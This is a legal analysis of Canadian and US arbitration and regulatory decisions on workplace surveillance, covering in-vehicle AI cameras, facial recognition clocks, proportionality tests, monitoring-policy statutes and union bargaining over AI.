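Cost alone does not determine how much weight an employer's interest receives. Suppose 200 warehouse workers each lose five minutes per shift at $24 an hour, which costs their employer $100,000 over 250 working days. The warehouse also has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost $5 million, for an expected cost of $50,000. The lost minutes cost twice as much, but an arbitrator would probably give the accident risk more weight. Stout describes a consensus that greater risks to health and safety can justify a carefully tailored intrusion.

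Safety is a stronger reason for monitoring than productivity. If an employer waits for proof of danger, someone may be injured first, while waiting for proof of slow work loses the employer some money. Workers also benefit from avoiding accidents but may gain nothing from working faster. And all employers always want more output, so if that were enough to justify monitoring, they could monitor everyone.

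The last reason applies to safety too. Every workplace has some risk, so arbitrators ask for a link to a particular hazard, and Stout refused to treat general duties as decisive. Without that requirement, employers could present almost any productivity tool as a safety tool. For example, a sensor that detects fatigue also records who is moving slowly.

### When the purpose changes

Employers often collect data for one reason and later use it for another. CUPE's *Wearable tracking and biometric monitoring*, a fact sheet from Canada's largest union, warns that employers may use data from "safety" devices for discipline, or to argue that an injured worker's own fatigue caused the accident. In *Eastmond*, Justice Lemieux considered it a safeguard that CP could not use security footage to measure productivity, because that would be a new purpose.

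Crljenica (2026) ruled on this problem in *Autoliv Canada Inc. and Unifor Local 1941* on 13 May. A lift-truck driver at an Ontario plant spilled the contents of a barrel and hit a traffic mirror. The company dismissed him after concluding from that day's video, its only evidence, that he had far exceeded his allowed breaks.

In a letter included in the collective agreement, the company and the union agreed that the cameras would not monitor productivity or performance and that the company would not use the footage to discipline workers for either. But the company kept the right to use recordings for safety events, theft, property damage and misconduct.

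The union argued that the company could review footage only in response to a specific event, and only footage of that event. The driver had reported both mishaps himself, it said, so the rest of the review was a fishing expedition. It also argued that long breaks were a productivity issue, while the company called them time theft, a form of misconduct. The company said it had disciplined workers on the basis of video four times before without a grievance.

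Crljenica admitted the video. He found that the letter only restricted discipline for productivity or performance, and did not require a triggering event or a justification for looking. This was a preliminary ruling on admissibility, made before he had seen the footage or heard evidence. The company still has to prove that the breaks happened and that it had just cause. He commented that if the company's description proves accurate, the conduct is unlikely to be a productivity issue.

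Much therefore depends on whether the employer calls the conduct time theft or low productivity. A worker who takes a forty-minute break instead of fifteen also produces less, so the same facts can support either description. Dishonesty is the best way to distinguish them, because time theft means knowingly taking pay for time not worked, while a slow worker deceives nobody. An employer that alleges time theft to get its footage admitted should then have to prove the dishonesty. Otherwise, a promise not to monitor productivity would offer little protection against software that counts idle minutes and reports them as misconduct.

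Other employers lost because they had promised to limit their use of cameras. Crljenica recounts a 1987 Niagara Falls case in which the agreement said that cameras were "for security purposes only". The arbitrator excluded the footage because the discipline was unrelated to security. Canadian Pacific had told employees that it would review its yard cameras only to investigate theft or break-ins. In two 2015 awards, the arbitrator held it to that promise, although the company had made it in a notice to staff and not in the collective agreement.

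Crljenica concluded from these cases that arbitrators exclude evidence an employer obtained by violating the collective agreement. They may still admit footage when the employer broke a procedural rule rather than a promise about the purpose of filming. Canadian Labour Reporter (2015) describes an Ottawa school board that filmed staff covertly without following its own rules. Arbitrator Paula Knopf admitted the recordings because the breaches had not prejudiced the worker's case.

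A union has less to rely on when the employer has promised nothing. In 2018 a New Brunswick court overturned an arbitrator who had excluded hidden-camera footage of paper mill workers using colleagues' employee numbers to get supplies from a vending machine. According to OHS Insider's *OK to Use Secret Video Surveillance Film to Discipline Employees*, the court found nothing in the law or the collective agreement that prohibited it. Fasken's *Probative Video Evidence* (2025) describes a case in which a camera that protected people in a residence helped prove time theft by a janitor, and the tribunal upheld his dismissal.

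These rulings give employers a reason to promise little or to list many purposes. Rideauwood's policy limited the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected, but those purposes included productivity, performance evaluation and "corrective action", so the limit excluded almost nothing.

A better approach is to ask whether the employer could have justified collecting the data for the new purpose. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did roughly this in *Video cameras in the workplace* (2004). A railway manager had used cameras meant for tracking trains to zoom in on two employees leaving the yard during working hours. The assistant commissioner upheld their complaints because the railway had shown no persistent problem with absences and had tried nothing less intrusive. Under that approach, Autoliv would have had to show that it had a problem with long breaks.

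The employer's best reply is that managers should not have to ignore serious misconduct they discover by chance. If the footage of the spill had shown an assault, few people would want it excluded. But managers who run a program over six months of recordings to find every long break are searching for misconduct, while managers who watch one day's video because of a spill are not. The employer should need a reason for such a search.

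### Scanning faces to record hours

PHS Community Services Society, a non-profit in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, wants to replace manual time-keeping with a facial recognition clock. Workers would scan their faces at the start and end of each shift and break. In November 2026 their union, CUPE Local 5536, told members it opposed the plan, calling the technology "debasing". There is no arbitration award yet.

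The employer, PHS, has a good case. Wilson reports that its chief executive, Micheal Vonn, said a run of payroll errors needs an urgent fix. That need is specific and already exists, and workers share it. Vonn, a former policy director of the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, said the system would use photos only to confirm identity and delete them immediately, and that its purpose was not to catch people who are five minutes late. PHS can also cite the fingerprint clock that an arbitrator upheld in the same province.

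PHS's argument is weakest in linking payroll errors to face scans. If the errors come from illegible timesheets or mistakes in copying hours, a card or a PIN would fix them. A face scan adds something only if workers are clocking in for each other, and Vonn's reported reasons do not include that. PHS has therefore shown a legitimate interest in an electronic clock but hardly any in a biometric one. Vonn compares the scan to unlocking a phone, but phone owners choose to unlock their phones that way.

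The union could accept the clock and still insist on written limits. A scan at every break records exactly how long each break lasted, which is the kind of evidence Autoliv used. Vonn gave the assurance about lateness to a news agency. The Canadian Pacific awards suggest that an undertaking to employees can keep such data out of a discipline hearing, so the union would benefit from getting the same assurance in a letter.

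### Recording workers to train AI

Suppose an insurer records its claims handlers' keystrokes and screens to train an AI system that may later do their jobs. It does not discipline anyone over the recordings.

The insurer can argue that employers have always studied how people work in order to mechanize that work, and that lowering costs is an ordinary business aim. The recordings show work done on the insurer's own equipment, and Abramsky found that employees who know about monitoring have a very low expectation of privacy there. The insurer can remove names, since the system can learn the task without them. It may also have no other way to get examples of how its staff handle claims.

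The insurer has a strong argument if it announces the recording in advance and limits it to the claims software. The argument is much weaker if the insurer reuses keystroke logs that it collected for security. On Justice Lemieux's reasoning, that would be a new purpose, which the insurer would have to justify separately. Recording everything typed on the computer would also capture passwords and private messages, which the AI does not need. If a software vendor uses the recordings to build products for other companies, the interest is partly the vendor's, and the insurer would have to explain what its own business gains.

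None of these limits addresses the claims handlers' main worry, which is probably losing their jobs to the finished system. Reducing staff is normally within management rights unless the agreement restricts it, so the prospect of layoffs does not make the purpose illegitimate. That prospect also counts for little when arbitrators balance interests, because they mainly weigh the employer's need against the loss of privacy, and job loss is a different harm. The insurer could meet every privacy objection by removing names, warning staff and recording only work, and still use the recordings to train a system that replaces the workers.

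## Whether monitoring is proportionate

Once an employer has shown a legitimate interest in monitoring its workers, the arbitrator considers whether the monitoring is proportionate. This means asking whether the measure is rationally linked to its purpose, whether something less intrusive would achieve that purpose, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The most detailed recent awards concern cameras inside vehicles. Many of these cameras now come with software that analyses the driver throughout the trip, which makes each of these questions harder to answer.

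### Where the steps come from

The steps come from Canadian constitutional law. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a statute under which anyone caught with an illegal drug had to prove that he was not a trafficker. Chief Justice Dickson set out what the government must show to justify this limit on the presumption of innocence. The objective must be important enough to override a right. The means must then be rationally connected to the objective, impair the right "as little as possible", and have effects proportionate to what they achieve. The statute failed the rational connection step because possessing a small amount of a drug does not suggest an intention to sell it.

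The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments, so *Oakes* does not directly apply to a private employer. Ritu Khullar, then a labour lawyer in Edmonton, traces how arbitrators came to use it anyway in *Influence of Oakes Outside the Charter, Specifically Labour Arbitration Jurisprudence*. In a 1990 award, *Doman Forest Products*, arbitrator Vickers ruled on a secret video of an employee whom the company suspected of abusing sick leave. He considered whether it was reasonable to order surveillance, whether the company carried it out reasonably, and whether the company could have obtained the evidence another way. He did not cite *Oakes*, but Khullar thinks his questions echo it.

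Arbitrator Sims openly cited *Oakes* in *Peace Country Health* (2007), a case about a consent form that gave an Alberta health employer details of its employees' illnesses and treatment. He thought the phrase "a reasonable balance" was too vague on its own and that separate questions would make the analysis more sensitive to the interests at stake. For example, an employer adapting a job for a sick employee normally needs to know when she can return and what she cannot do, but not her diagnosis. Khullar also reads the KVP award as a proportionality analysis, although it came two decades before *Oakes*. On that reading, the company's rule had no rational connection to Veronneau's ability to repair machines, and dismissal was out of proportion to a few small debts.

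Arbitrator Lynk, whom Khullar quotes on secret surveillance, held that an employer need not exhaust every alternative but must explain why readily available, less intrusive methods would not have worked. Some Ontario arbitrators have rejected the whole approach, holding that employees have no general right to privacy, and employers therefore have nothing to justify, unless a contract or statute grants that right.

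Arbitrators also differ on whether a measure must pass every step. Under *Oakes* it must. In British Columbia, arbitrators often weigh the steps together as factors, using the list from *Kadant Carmanah*, an award on plant cameras. De Aguayo applied that list in the logging-road case. Under this approach, a strong safety concern may make up for a limited search for alternatives.

The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025), the province's privacy regulator, reviewed the use of cameras in the cabs of delivery vehicles at Crane Supply, a pipe and valve distributor. It found that the cameras' benefits outweighed the harm to drivers, but ruled against the company because the company had not seriously looked into recording less. An arbitrator who only weighed benefit against harm would probably have left the cameras as they were.

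### Buses in Montreal

In 2023 the bus company Coach Canada replaced its old cameras with a system from the American vendor Samsara. One camera on each bus filmed the road. Another filmed the driver from head to knees, with sound, from the moment the engine started until 15 minutes after it stopped. Samsara stored the footage for 90 days, and managers could view it at any time. The drivers' union filed a grievance under Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which protects dignity, privacy and fair and reasonable working conditions and, unlike the Canadian Charter, binds private employers.

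In her award of 28 August 2025, arbitrator Francine Lamy required the company to justify each function of the system separately. She allowed the main function, in which the software looks for tailgating, running red lights, phone use and unfastened seat belts, and extracts a clip of 2 to 10 seconds of each suspected incident. Samsara's staff check each clip and send only confirmed incidents to management. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec court draws hard line between legal and illegal employee monitoring*, Lamy relied on the company's legal duty to carry passengers safely and on strict oversight by Quebec's transport authorities. Fasken's *AI-enabled Monitoring Systems in Vehicles* notes that the drivers also operate heavy vehicles.

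Four other functions failed:

- **Live viewing.** Managers could watch a driver in real time for up to ten minutes per bus per month. The company could not explain why it needed this when the software already reported dangerous driving.
- **Free access to recordings.** Managers could watch footage from trips on which nothing had happened, and so could check on drivers for any purpose.
- **Driver photos.** The page that showed where each bus was also displayed a picture of its driver, taken by the cab camera and replaced every two minutes. That comes to 240 pictures in an eight-hour shift.
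- **Training clips.** The company circulated videos of incidents to its staff. It blurred some faces, but colleagues could still recognize the driver.

Lamy found that the company had not shown that these functions were rationally linked to preventing accidents, or that they were proportionate or otherwise justified. The photos are the clearest example, because showing a driver's face on a map does nothing to prevent a collision. Live viewing is more plausibly connected to safety, because a manager might spot a drowsy driver, but the company already had a less intrusive way to do that.

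The hours the camera covered also counted against the company. HR Insider's *Consider the Legal Ramifications Before Deploying AI for HR Functions* reports that Lamy noted that recording began when the driver was alone at the garage and that the system could be used to follow drivers during breaks. She cited court decisions comparing continuous surveillance to a foreman who never stops watching.

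She gave the company 90 days to switch the four functions off or cancel its subscription to them. It may use training clips again only if nobody can identify the driver or the driver expressly consents. Each driver received $100, which covered only the period after new owners bought the company in December 2024, because insolvency proceedings had released the company from earlier claims.

Summaries of the award differ on what Lamy objected to about the stored footage. According to Canadian HR Reporter, it was managers' unrestricted access. According to Fasken and HR Insider, it was keeping footage unrelated to incidents when managers could see it at their discretion. If the problem was access, the company could comply by blocking managers from recordings that Samsara continues to store, but if it was storage, Samsara would have to delete them.

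Lamy's method suits software well because vendors sell functions in bundles. A union can object to live viewing without also having to defeat crash detection, and an employer cannot use the case for crash detection to justify the rest of the package.

### Tree fallers on the road to work

In the logging-road award, arbitrator Jacquie de Aguayo reached a very different result on a similar Samsara system and gave each worker $4,000. Rehn Enterprises employs tree fallers in British Columbia, who ride to and from the forest in company pickups for two to three paid hours a day. In February 2023 the company began fitting the trucks with one camera that faced the road and another that filmed everyone in the cab and recorded their conversations. It issued a policy only in September, six months after the union filed its grievance.

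According to BC FIPA, a privacy advocacy group, the union accepted the GPS tracking and the road-facing video while the truck was moving. It challenged the camera and microphone inside the cab, and the road-facing video while the truck stood idle.

Justice Butler's 2025 judgment in the province's Court of Appeal, *Rehn Enterprises Ltd. v. United Steelworkers, Local 1-1937*, describes de Aguayo's July 2024 reasoning. She accepted that the trucks were workplaces but found that the fallers were not working in the ordinary sense while riding in them. They held highly personal conversations, and she considered the time "analogous to off duty time in a lunchroom or lounge area". Their privacy interest was therefore high.

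She then dealt with the company's purposes one at a time, and each failed for a different reason:

| Purpose of the cab-facing camera | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Improving habits by letting the fallers know that someone was watching | The link to safety was speculative and tenuous |
| Catching risky acts, such as phone use or an unfastened seat belt | The link was real, but the company had no evidence that it had tried anything milder |
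| Collecting evidence about road safety to use against the forestry company that hired Rehn | It gathered personal information for something unrelated to managing employees |

The last reason came from British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act, which lets an employer collect certain personal information without consent only if that is reasonable for establishing, managing or ending the employment relationship.

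De Aguayo objected most strongly to the argument from deterrence. If constant surveillance counted as a safety measure merely because it changes behaviour, she wrote, employees' privacy rights would be "illusory in virtually every case". Her objection is strong against an employer with no evidence, since any camera might make someone behave better, but weaker against one that can measure the improvement. Crane Supply gave the Quebec regulator five more months of incident reports, in which phone use and unfastened belts fell month by month, and the regulator accepted the cameras as effective. But those reports came from the cameras, so they could not show how drivers had behaved before installation.

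Rehn's handling of the system weakened its case. Its policy listed "managing employee performance" among the authorized uses and, as CLAC reports, left the words "conduct", "infraction" and "incident" undefined. The company gave the fallers too little information, and gave it too late. It had not asked how Samsara handled or protected the recordings, and clips that set off an alert stayed on Samsara's platform indefinitely. HR Insider's *Watching Out For Privacy* reports that the software produced alerts often and sometimes by mistake. An alert could also lead a manager to footage of someone vaping, and then to an investigation unrelated to road safety. De Aguayo ordered the company to turn off the cab-facing cameras immediately and delete the stored footage.

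Rehn challenged the award before the Labour Relations Board and the Court of Appeal at the same time. The Board dismissed its application on the merits on 6 January 2025, and in April the court refused to hear its appeal. Since 2019 the court has been able to review an arbitrator's award only if the award is based on a point of general law unrelated to a collective agreement, labour relations or the related facts. Rehn argued that de Aguayo had invented a legal test by treating paid travel as off-duty time. Butler held that de Aguayo had made a finding of fact and applied settled principles to it.

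The Court of Appeal therefore did not rule on whether cab-facing cameras are reasonable. Its decision matters more for who settles such questions. Proportionality depends heavily on the facts, so in British Columbia the arbitrator's view will nearly always stand unless the board intervenes. The province is unlikely to get a single appeal ruling on which cameras employers may install.

### Concrete trucks

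Innocon, an Ontario concrete company, successfully defended its use of cameras in drivers' cabs after the union challenged its discipline of a driver caught by one of them. The union argued at the outset that the company should not have had cameras in the cabs at all. Collisions had lowered the company's safety rating and raised concerns at the transport ministry. Arbitrator Laura Trachuk considered this a serious problem for the drivers' safety and for the business, since a poor rating threatened the company's survival and therefore the union members' jobs.

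HRD reports that Trachuk accepted that the cameras affected the drivers' privacy but found the effect limited, because "only a small amount of footage is even viewed" and the employer received even less. OHS Insider's *Trucking firm can install in-vehicle cameras to ensure safe driving*, which dates the award to 5 February 2019, adds that nobody watched the drivers in real time and that the company saved footage and imposed discipline only when there was an incident. The union also argued that the cameras were a dangerous distraction, but Trachuk thought they would probably make driving safer.

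Innocon had a record of collisions, so Trachuk did not have to decide whether a company without one could install the same cameras. Arbitrator Ken Saunders had addressed that question in 2018, in a British Columbia case about cement trucks at Lafarge Canada. According to Roper Greyell's *Safety v. Privacy* (2019), he held that an employer does not need past safety violations to justify visible cameras, and that the nature of the workplace can be enough. The trucks carry heavy liquid loads on crowded city streets. Each had four cameras around the outside and one in the cab, and the system sent in a 20-second clip only after an event such as a collision, hard braking or excessive speed. Lafarge could not watch live. It gave notice and training, then disciplined nobody on the basis of the clips for 120 days.

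Quebec's courts reached a similar result for Lafarge's concrete mixers in the province. HR Insider's *Installing Camera in Truck to Analyze Accident Causes Is Valid Safety Measure* reports that in 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision of an arbitrator who considered driving the mixers inherently dangerous, even without a history of incidents. But in *Syndicat des travailleurs et travailleuses de Sysco-Québec-CSN et Sysco Services alimentaires* (2016), arbitrator Francine Beaulieu had rejected triggered cameras in food delivery trucks that nobody had shown to be unusually dangerous. Saunders disagreed with her view that an employer must also show a problem with its own drivers.

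The Lafarge awards are hard to reconcile with *Irving*, where the employer needed evidence of an alcohol problem even though the mill was dangerous. The best explanation is that an employer needs less evidence for a milder intrusion, and Saunders treated a visible camera that saves 20 seconds of footage after a hard stop as mild. On that reasoning, his award does not help an employer whose system records the whole shift.

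### Why the results differ

| | Coach Canada | Rehn | Innocon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Passenger buses | Pickups carrying fallers to work | Concrete trucks |
| Time covered | Whole trips, breaks and 15 minutes after the engine stopped | Paid travel, passengers included | Footage saved only around incidents |
| Who could see what | Managers could view anything, live or stored | Authorized managers, for broad and undefined reasons | The employer received few clips |
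| Source of the privacy right | Quebec's Charter | A provincial privacy statute | Arbitrators' own balancing |
| Result | Detection allowed, four functions barred, $100 each | Cab-facing cameras off, $4,000 each | Cameras allowed |

The source of the privacy right seems to explain the least about how these cases were decided. Quebec's Charter has a higher status than an ordinary statute, yet Lamy left the core of the system running, while de Aguayo shut down the cab-facing cameras under an ordinary statute and awarded forty times as much per person. The source has more effect on what each side must do. In British Columbia, the employer needs consent unless the collection is reasonable. In Quebec's private sector, the Commission holds that even consent cannot excuse unnecessary collection, so a form that drivers sign on their first day would not justify the collection. Most private-sector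 employees in Ontario have no such statute, so the union depends on how much weight the arbitrator gives to privacy.

Safety duties explain more of the difference between these cases. Coach Canada carries passengers under close regulation, and a concrete truck can kill other road users. De Aguayo acknowledged that Rehn's fallers also faced real danger on logging roads, but she found that they were already alert to it and that the risk was not unusual for driving in remote areas. The camera also filmed and recorded passengers. The policy listed eating as a distraction, but filming a passenger eating does little for road safety.

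Whether workers are on or off duty matters as much. If Rehn had put the same system in a logging truck with one driver at work in the cab, the finding of a high privacy interest would have lost most of its support, and the company's failure to try milder measures would have counted for less. The federal privacy commissioner has also treated off-duty recording as a separate problem. The *Investigation into Trimac's use of an audio and video surveillance device* (2022) examined a trucking company whose system captured sound whenever the truck was on or idling. The system kept only the eight seconds before an event and the four seconds after, as Joli-Coeur, LaRoche and Rolland (2025) explain in *Video surveillance at work*. The commissioner's office still objected, because drivers might be off duty when the system picked up their voices.

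Limits on who sees the footage help only if the employer has a sound reason for recording. At Sysco, only brief clips existed and an outside service screened them before managers saw any, but the company lost because it had not shown enough danger to justify the footage. Coach Canada had a sound reason but almost no limits on viewing, and it kept only the part of the system that had limits.

### When software analyses every second

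Trachuk relied on how little of the footage anyone watched, as Justice Lemieux had in *Eastmond*, and her reasoning has the same weakness when a program analyses all of it. Suppose the software flags ten ten-second clips from a driver's nine-hour shift. Managers see 100 seconds, or about 0.3% of the shift, but the software has analysed all of it. Whether this system intrudes less than a supervisor who rides along for one full day a month depends on whether being analysed by a machine counts as being watched.

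One argument for automated monitoring is that it intrudes less than a manager watching the recordings. Drivers mind a manager seeing them sing, cry, argue on a break or scratch themselves, and a program that detects only phone use and unfastened seat belts does not report any of that. A supervisor with free access to the recordings can also search for mistakes by a driver he dislikes, while the program checks everyone for the same acts. The Quebec regulator accepted part of this argument in the Crane Supply case. The software sent branch managers a daily list of events and drivers with no images, and the policy forbade general observation of employees. The regulator concluded that the intrusion was not equivalent to continuous surveillance.

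Those who think automated monitoring intrudes more reply that a foreman sometimes looks away and eventually goes home, so workers have always had moments that nobody judged. Software that checks every second removes those moments. It also creates new information about workers, such as a list of each time a driver reached for a phone. The Quebec regulator agreed that such reports are personal information in their own right, even without images. Although managers at Crane Supply rarely watched the video, the system still collected all of it and kept it for 14 days.

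The company lost the case on that last point. The regulator compared its system with older ones in Quebec awards, which saved a few seconds of recording when a sensor detected a sudden force on the vehicle. In the *Linde* case, about trucks that carried hydrogen, each recording lasted 12 seconds. Crane Supply's vice-president for human resources first told the investigator that he did not think such a system was available, then that some accidents involve no braking. The company later wrote that it wanted to see the whole sequence before and after an accident. The regulator found no evidence that a shorter recording would defeat the company's purposes. It ordered the company either to stop filming inside the cabs or to save only a limited number of seconds around an incident and stop filming when the engine stops.

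It also found that the written policy allowed managers to view footage for more reasons than the company claimed to use in practice, including possible grievances and discipline. It recommended rewriting the policy, much as Robinson in the KVP case had judged the rule as written and ignored the supervisors' leniency. This matters especially for stored video, because only a manager's restraint then keeps them from watching a full recording of a driver's past two weeks.

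A force sensor can detect a jolt without any video, but software that detects a phone in a driver's hand has to analyse the cab video continuously, because the image is its only evidence. If analysing a frame counts as collecting it, the order would rule out the phone and seat-belt detection that the regulator had just accepted as useful. The regulator noted that the company had not said whether its automatic reports could work without collecting everything.

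A sensible reading is that the order limits what the company keeps. Even the older systems held some video briefly, since a camera cannot save the eight seconds before a crash unless it was already recording. A camera could analyse each frame on board, discard it within seconds and store only the flagged clips. The software would still analyse drivers constantly, but there would be no archive for a manager to browse or a court to demand. On this reading, the less intrusive alternative to Crane Supply's system is the same software with different settings, and an employer would find it hard to argue that this was too costly.

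Discarding footage does not help if the software flags too much, because each mistaken alert sends a person a clip of someone who did nothing wrong. If a system produces 40 clips in a week and 30 are errors, most of the clips people watch are errors. The frequent false alerts at Rehn therefore bear on proportionality as well as on proof. Coach Canada reduced the problem by having Samsara's staff check the clips first. Drivers' own managers then don't see the mistaken clips, but strangers at the vendor do. An employer that argues that people view little of the footage should therefore have to show how many clips the system produced, how many were errors and who watched them. Trachuk's finding about small amounts of footage was of this kind.

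Harm from the analysis itself is harder to prove. A driver at Lafarge testified about the stress of the cab camera, according to Trucknews' *Balance dash cams and privacy rights*. But Saunders held that the test of intrusion is objective, so the feelings of individual employees are not relevant. In the Crane Supply case, the regulator accepted that a camera fixed on the driver could have psychological effects but had no evidence that these drivers had suffered any. When only software analyses the footage, a union cannot point to anything a manager saw, and most of the harm is the strain of constant observation, which an objective test can easily miss. An arbitrator applying that test can still consider how a reasonable driver would respond to nine hours of analysis a day. Evidence from the whole workforce, such as sick leave, turnover or a survey before and after installation, would support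 a union's case better than one driver's testimony.

The argument that monitoring is proportionate because managers view little footage is weakest where it assumes that limited viewing time will keep limiting what they learn. In 2019 a manager who wanted to know how often an Innocon driver yawned would have found almost no video to search, because the system saved only incidents. With 90 days of continuous recordings, as at Coach Canada, a manager could have a program find every yawn or personal call and watch only the results. The manager would still have viewed very little footage by the measure that Trachuk used. An arbitrator who approves continuous analysis because managers see few clips should therefore also specify what the software may look for, and require the employer to justify each addition as a new measure.

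## Notice, clarity and explanation

An employer whose monitoring is proportionate can still lose a case if workers did not know about it or could not tell what could be held against them. Employers usually reply that they gave notice, but "notice" can mean four different things. Suppose a courier company tracks its vans by GPS and suspends a driver over a long stop.

| What the company might tell her | Example | Do arbitrators ask for it? |
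|---|---|---|
| That the monitoring exists | The van reports its position and every stop | Yes, when they balance interests, though some accept secret filming of a suspect |
| What the rule is | A stop of over 15 minutes needs a dispatcher's approval | Yes, under the KVP conditions on clarity and notice |
| What a breach can lead to | A third long stop in a month can mean dismissal | Yes, if the employer relies on the rule to dismiss someone |
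| How the system reached this result | It counted Tuesday's stop as 21 minutes, from the last signal before an underground garage to the first one after it | Not as a separate requirement |

Notice, clarity and explanation are separate, and an employer can do well on one and badly on another. In the award that MacLean summarized, for example, the letters never stated the threshold. Telling workers only that monitoring exists can weaken their position by lowering the privacy they can expect, as in the Rideauwood case.

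### How far arbitrators require an explanation

The driver needs to know the rule and the penalty before she stops the van, so she can avoid trouble. She needs the explanation afterwards, so she can show that the van was in a garage. Robinson's six conditions deal only with what a worker knows before the breach. In the main camera cases, Lamy, de Aguayo and Trachuk decided what employers could record and view, but none of them ordered an employer to explain how its software had classified an event.

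Workers get some explanation indirectly, because an employer that disciplines someone has to prove what happened. A ten-second clip of a driver holding a phone needs little explanation, but a fatigue score of 82 does, and if the employer cannot say what produced the score, the arbitrator has little reason to rely on it. The employer faces this pressure only if it imposes a penalty and the union takes the case to a hearing, so a worker who loses a good route because of the same score may never learn why.

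Unions are trying to bargain for explanations. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), a 2025 CUPE guide recommends giving workers a right to a full explanation of any decision an AI system makes about them, and keeping AI out of discipline and discharge altogether.

A worker's ability to dispute an automated finding depends largely on the kind of explanation she gets. If a driver is told that "the software uses machine learning to detect drowsiness," she learns the method but has nothing to dispute. If she is told that "it counted eleven long blinks between 2:10 and 2:20," she can respond, perhaps by saying that she was driving into the sun. A clause that promises an explanation without specifying which kind will probably lead to only a description of the method.

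### Ontario's monitoring policy law

Ontario amended its *Employment Standards Act, 2000* in 2022 to require some employers to notify employees about electronic monitoring. An employer with 25 or more employees on 1 January must have a written policy by 1 March. The policy must state whether the employer monitors employees electronically. If so, it must also describe how and in what circumstances, and state the purposes for which the employer may use the information. Employees must receive a copy within 30 days of the policy's adoption or any change to it.

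The law requires employers to disclose monitoring but does not limit it. It gives workers no right to refuse, does not require the monitoring to be necessary, and expressly leaves employers free to use the information they collect. A policy would probably comply if it said that the employer monitors vehicles, scanners, cameras and computers throughout the working day and may use the results for any business purpose, including discipline. It would not have to mention the idle-time limits that lead to a warning.

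Enforcement is also limited. A non-union employee can complain to the labour ministry only about not receiving a copy of the policy, not about the policy being vague or wrong. A union, however, can enforce the Act through grievance arbitration as if it were part of the collective agreement. The Act does not cover banks, airlines, railways and other federally regulated employers.

Employers may argue that complying with the Act makes a policy reasonable. This argument is weak because the Act provides only that its own provisions do not limit employers. The limits that arbitrators apply come from the collective agreement and arbitral case law. Rideauwood, an Ontario employer, had a written monitoring policy, but Arbitrator Abramsky found parts of it unreasonable.

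The policy may be more useful to a union as evidence. If it lists only safety as a purpose and the employer then disciplines someone for slow work, the union can compare the policy to Canadian Pacific's notice to staff about its yard cameras, a notice that an arbitrator enforced. The employer will reply that the Act preserves its freedom to use the data. The union's best answer is that it is relying on the employer's own promise, and that nothing in the Act releases an employer from its promises.

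### Notice to the union

Notice to workers helps them comply, while notice to their union lets it object before the system is running. The timing matters because of the rule that workers obey first and grieve later. Rehn published its policy only after the union had grieved.

Ontario's labour relations statute has no general requirement that employers warn unions about new technology. The federal *Canada Labour Code* requires employers to give unions 120 days' notice of a technological change likely to affect the terms or security of employment of a significant number of employees. Ontario unions therefore depend on what their agreements provide, and the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) recently sought more from the province's hospitals.

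On 17 August 2026 a three-member interest arbitration board chaired by Colin Johnston set the terms of a new agreement between OPSEU and the hospitals represented by the Ontario Hospital Association. The award covered 14,000 allied and paramedical employees in 65 bargaining units at 57 hospitals. One of about 20 non-wage issues was the union's proposed clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI.

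OPSEU's president, JP Hornick, told Global News that the union was mainly concerned about job losses, the replacement of job functions and the use of AI to monitor work. Hornick did not want employers to introduce AI "without workers' voices being present". The board rejected the clause. According to Canadian HR Reporter, it saw no need to change the agreement's existing article on technological change because the wording was already broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

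If a hospital brings in AI scheduling without notice and then argues that software is not a technological change, OPSEU can quote the board's reading of the same article between the same parties. A grievance arbitrator does not have to follow that reading, but would need a good reason not to.

Still, OPSEU's proposed clause would probably have covered more than an article on technological change, which commonly applies once an employer has decided on a change that will significantly affect employees. The clause would have applied to any use of AI, and as soon as a hospital anticipated it. Suppose a hospital switches on a feature that drafts patient notes and also records how long each therapist takes to approve them. Under such an article, the hospital could say that it owes no notice because nobody's job has changed significantly, even though it now measures every therapist's speed.

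There is also a reasonable case against OPSEU's wording. AI now comes in ordinary updates to email, scheduling and imaging software, so a duty to report every anticipated use would flood the union with trivial notices and start arguments about what counts as AI. A narrower clause could require notice whenever software will monitor, score or help discipline staff, whether or not it uses AI. The agreement expires on 31 March 2027, so the union can soon propose such a clause. It would have a better chance of success if it could show that a hospital had introduced such a system without telling the union.

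### Bargaining over cameras in the United States

American federal law requires an employer with a union to bargain over working conditions as well as give notice of changes. *NLRB Weakens Ability of Employers to Rely on Management Rights Clauses*, by Ripple and Looby, lists the installation of security cameras among the subjects that require bargaining. The employer must tell the union about its plan and, if asked, negotiate until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, it may install the cameras. Unlike a Canadian arbitrator, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces this duty, does not decide whether the cameras are reasonable.

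On 29 September 2025 an NLRB judge, Michael Rosas, ruled that InfraSource, which installs gas pipelines, had broken the law by putting cameras in its vehicles without bargaining (Bloomberg Law, *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says*, 2025). He also found that it had unlawfully punished workers for covering the lenses (Campbell, *NLRB Judge Dings Pipeline Co. For Forcing Cams On Workers*, 2025). The Operating Engineers and the Plumbers and Pipefitters, which represent InfraSource workers at seven sites in Washington state, had complained of verbal warnings and suspensions. In Canada, covering a lens would normally be insubordination.

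The ruling is not final, and the company does not have to carry out the judge's order until the full board rules. The docket for the NLRB's *InfraSource Services, LLC* (2024) shows that on 10 December 2025 the company asked the board to overturn the ruling, and that the Plumbers and Pipefitters filed their own objections two weeks later. The last brief arrived in January 2026. According to the NLRB, a companion case that Rosas decided on the same day as this one was still open in August 2026.

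The main uncertainty is how easily a union can sign away its right to bargain. Endurance Environmental Solutions, a waste hauler, put cameras in all 400 of its trucks without bargaining. It relied mainly on a clause that let it "implement changes in equipment", according to the law firm Littler. A judge accepted this under the 2019 "contract coverage" standard, which let employers act without bargaining if the agreement's ordinary wording covered the action, even if it did not mention the action specifically. In December 2024 the NLRB replaced that standard with one requiring a "clear and unmistakable" waiver, so a clause about equipment would not be enough unless it plainly gave up the right to bargain over surveillance.

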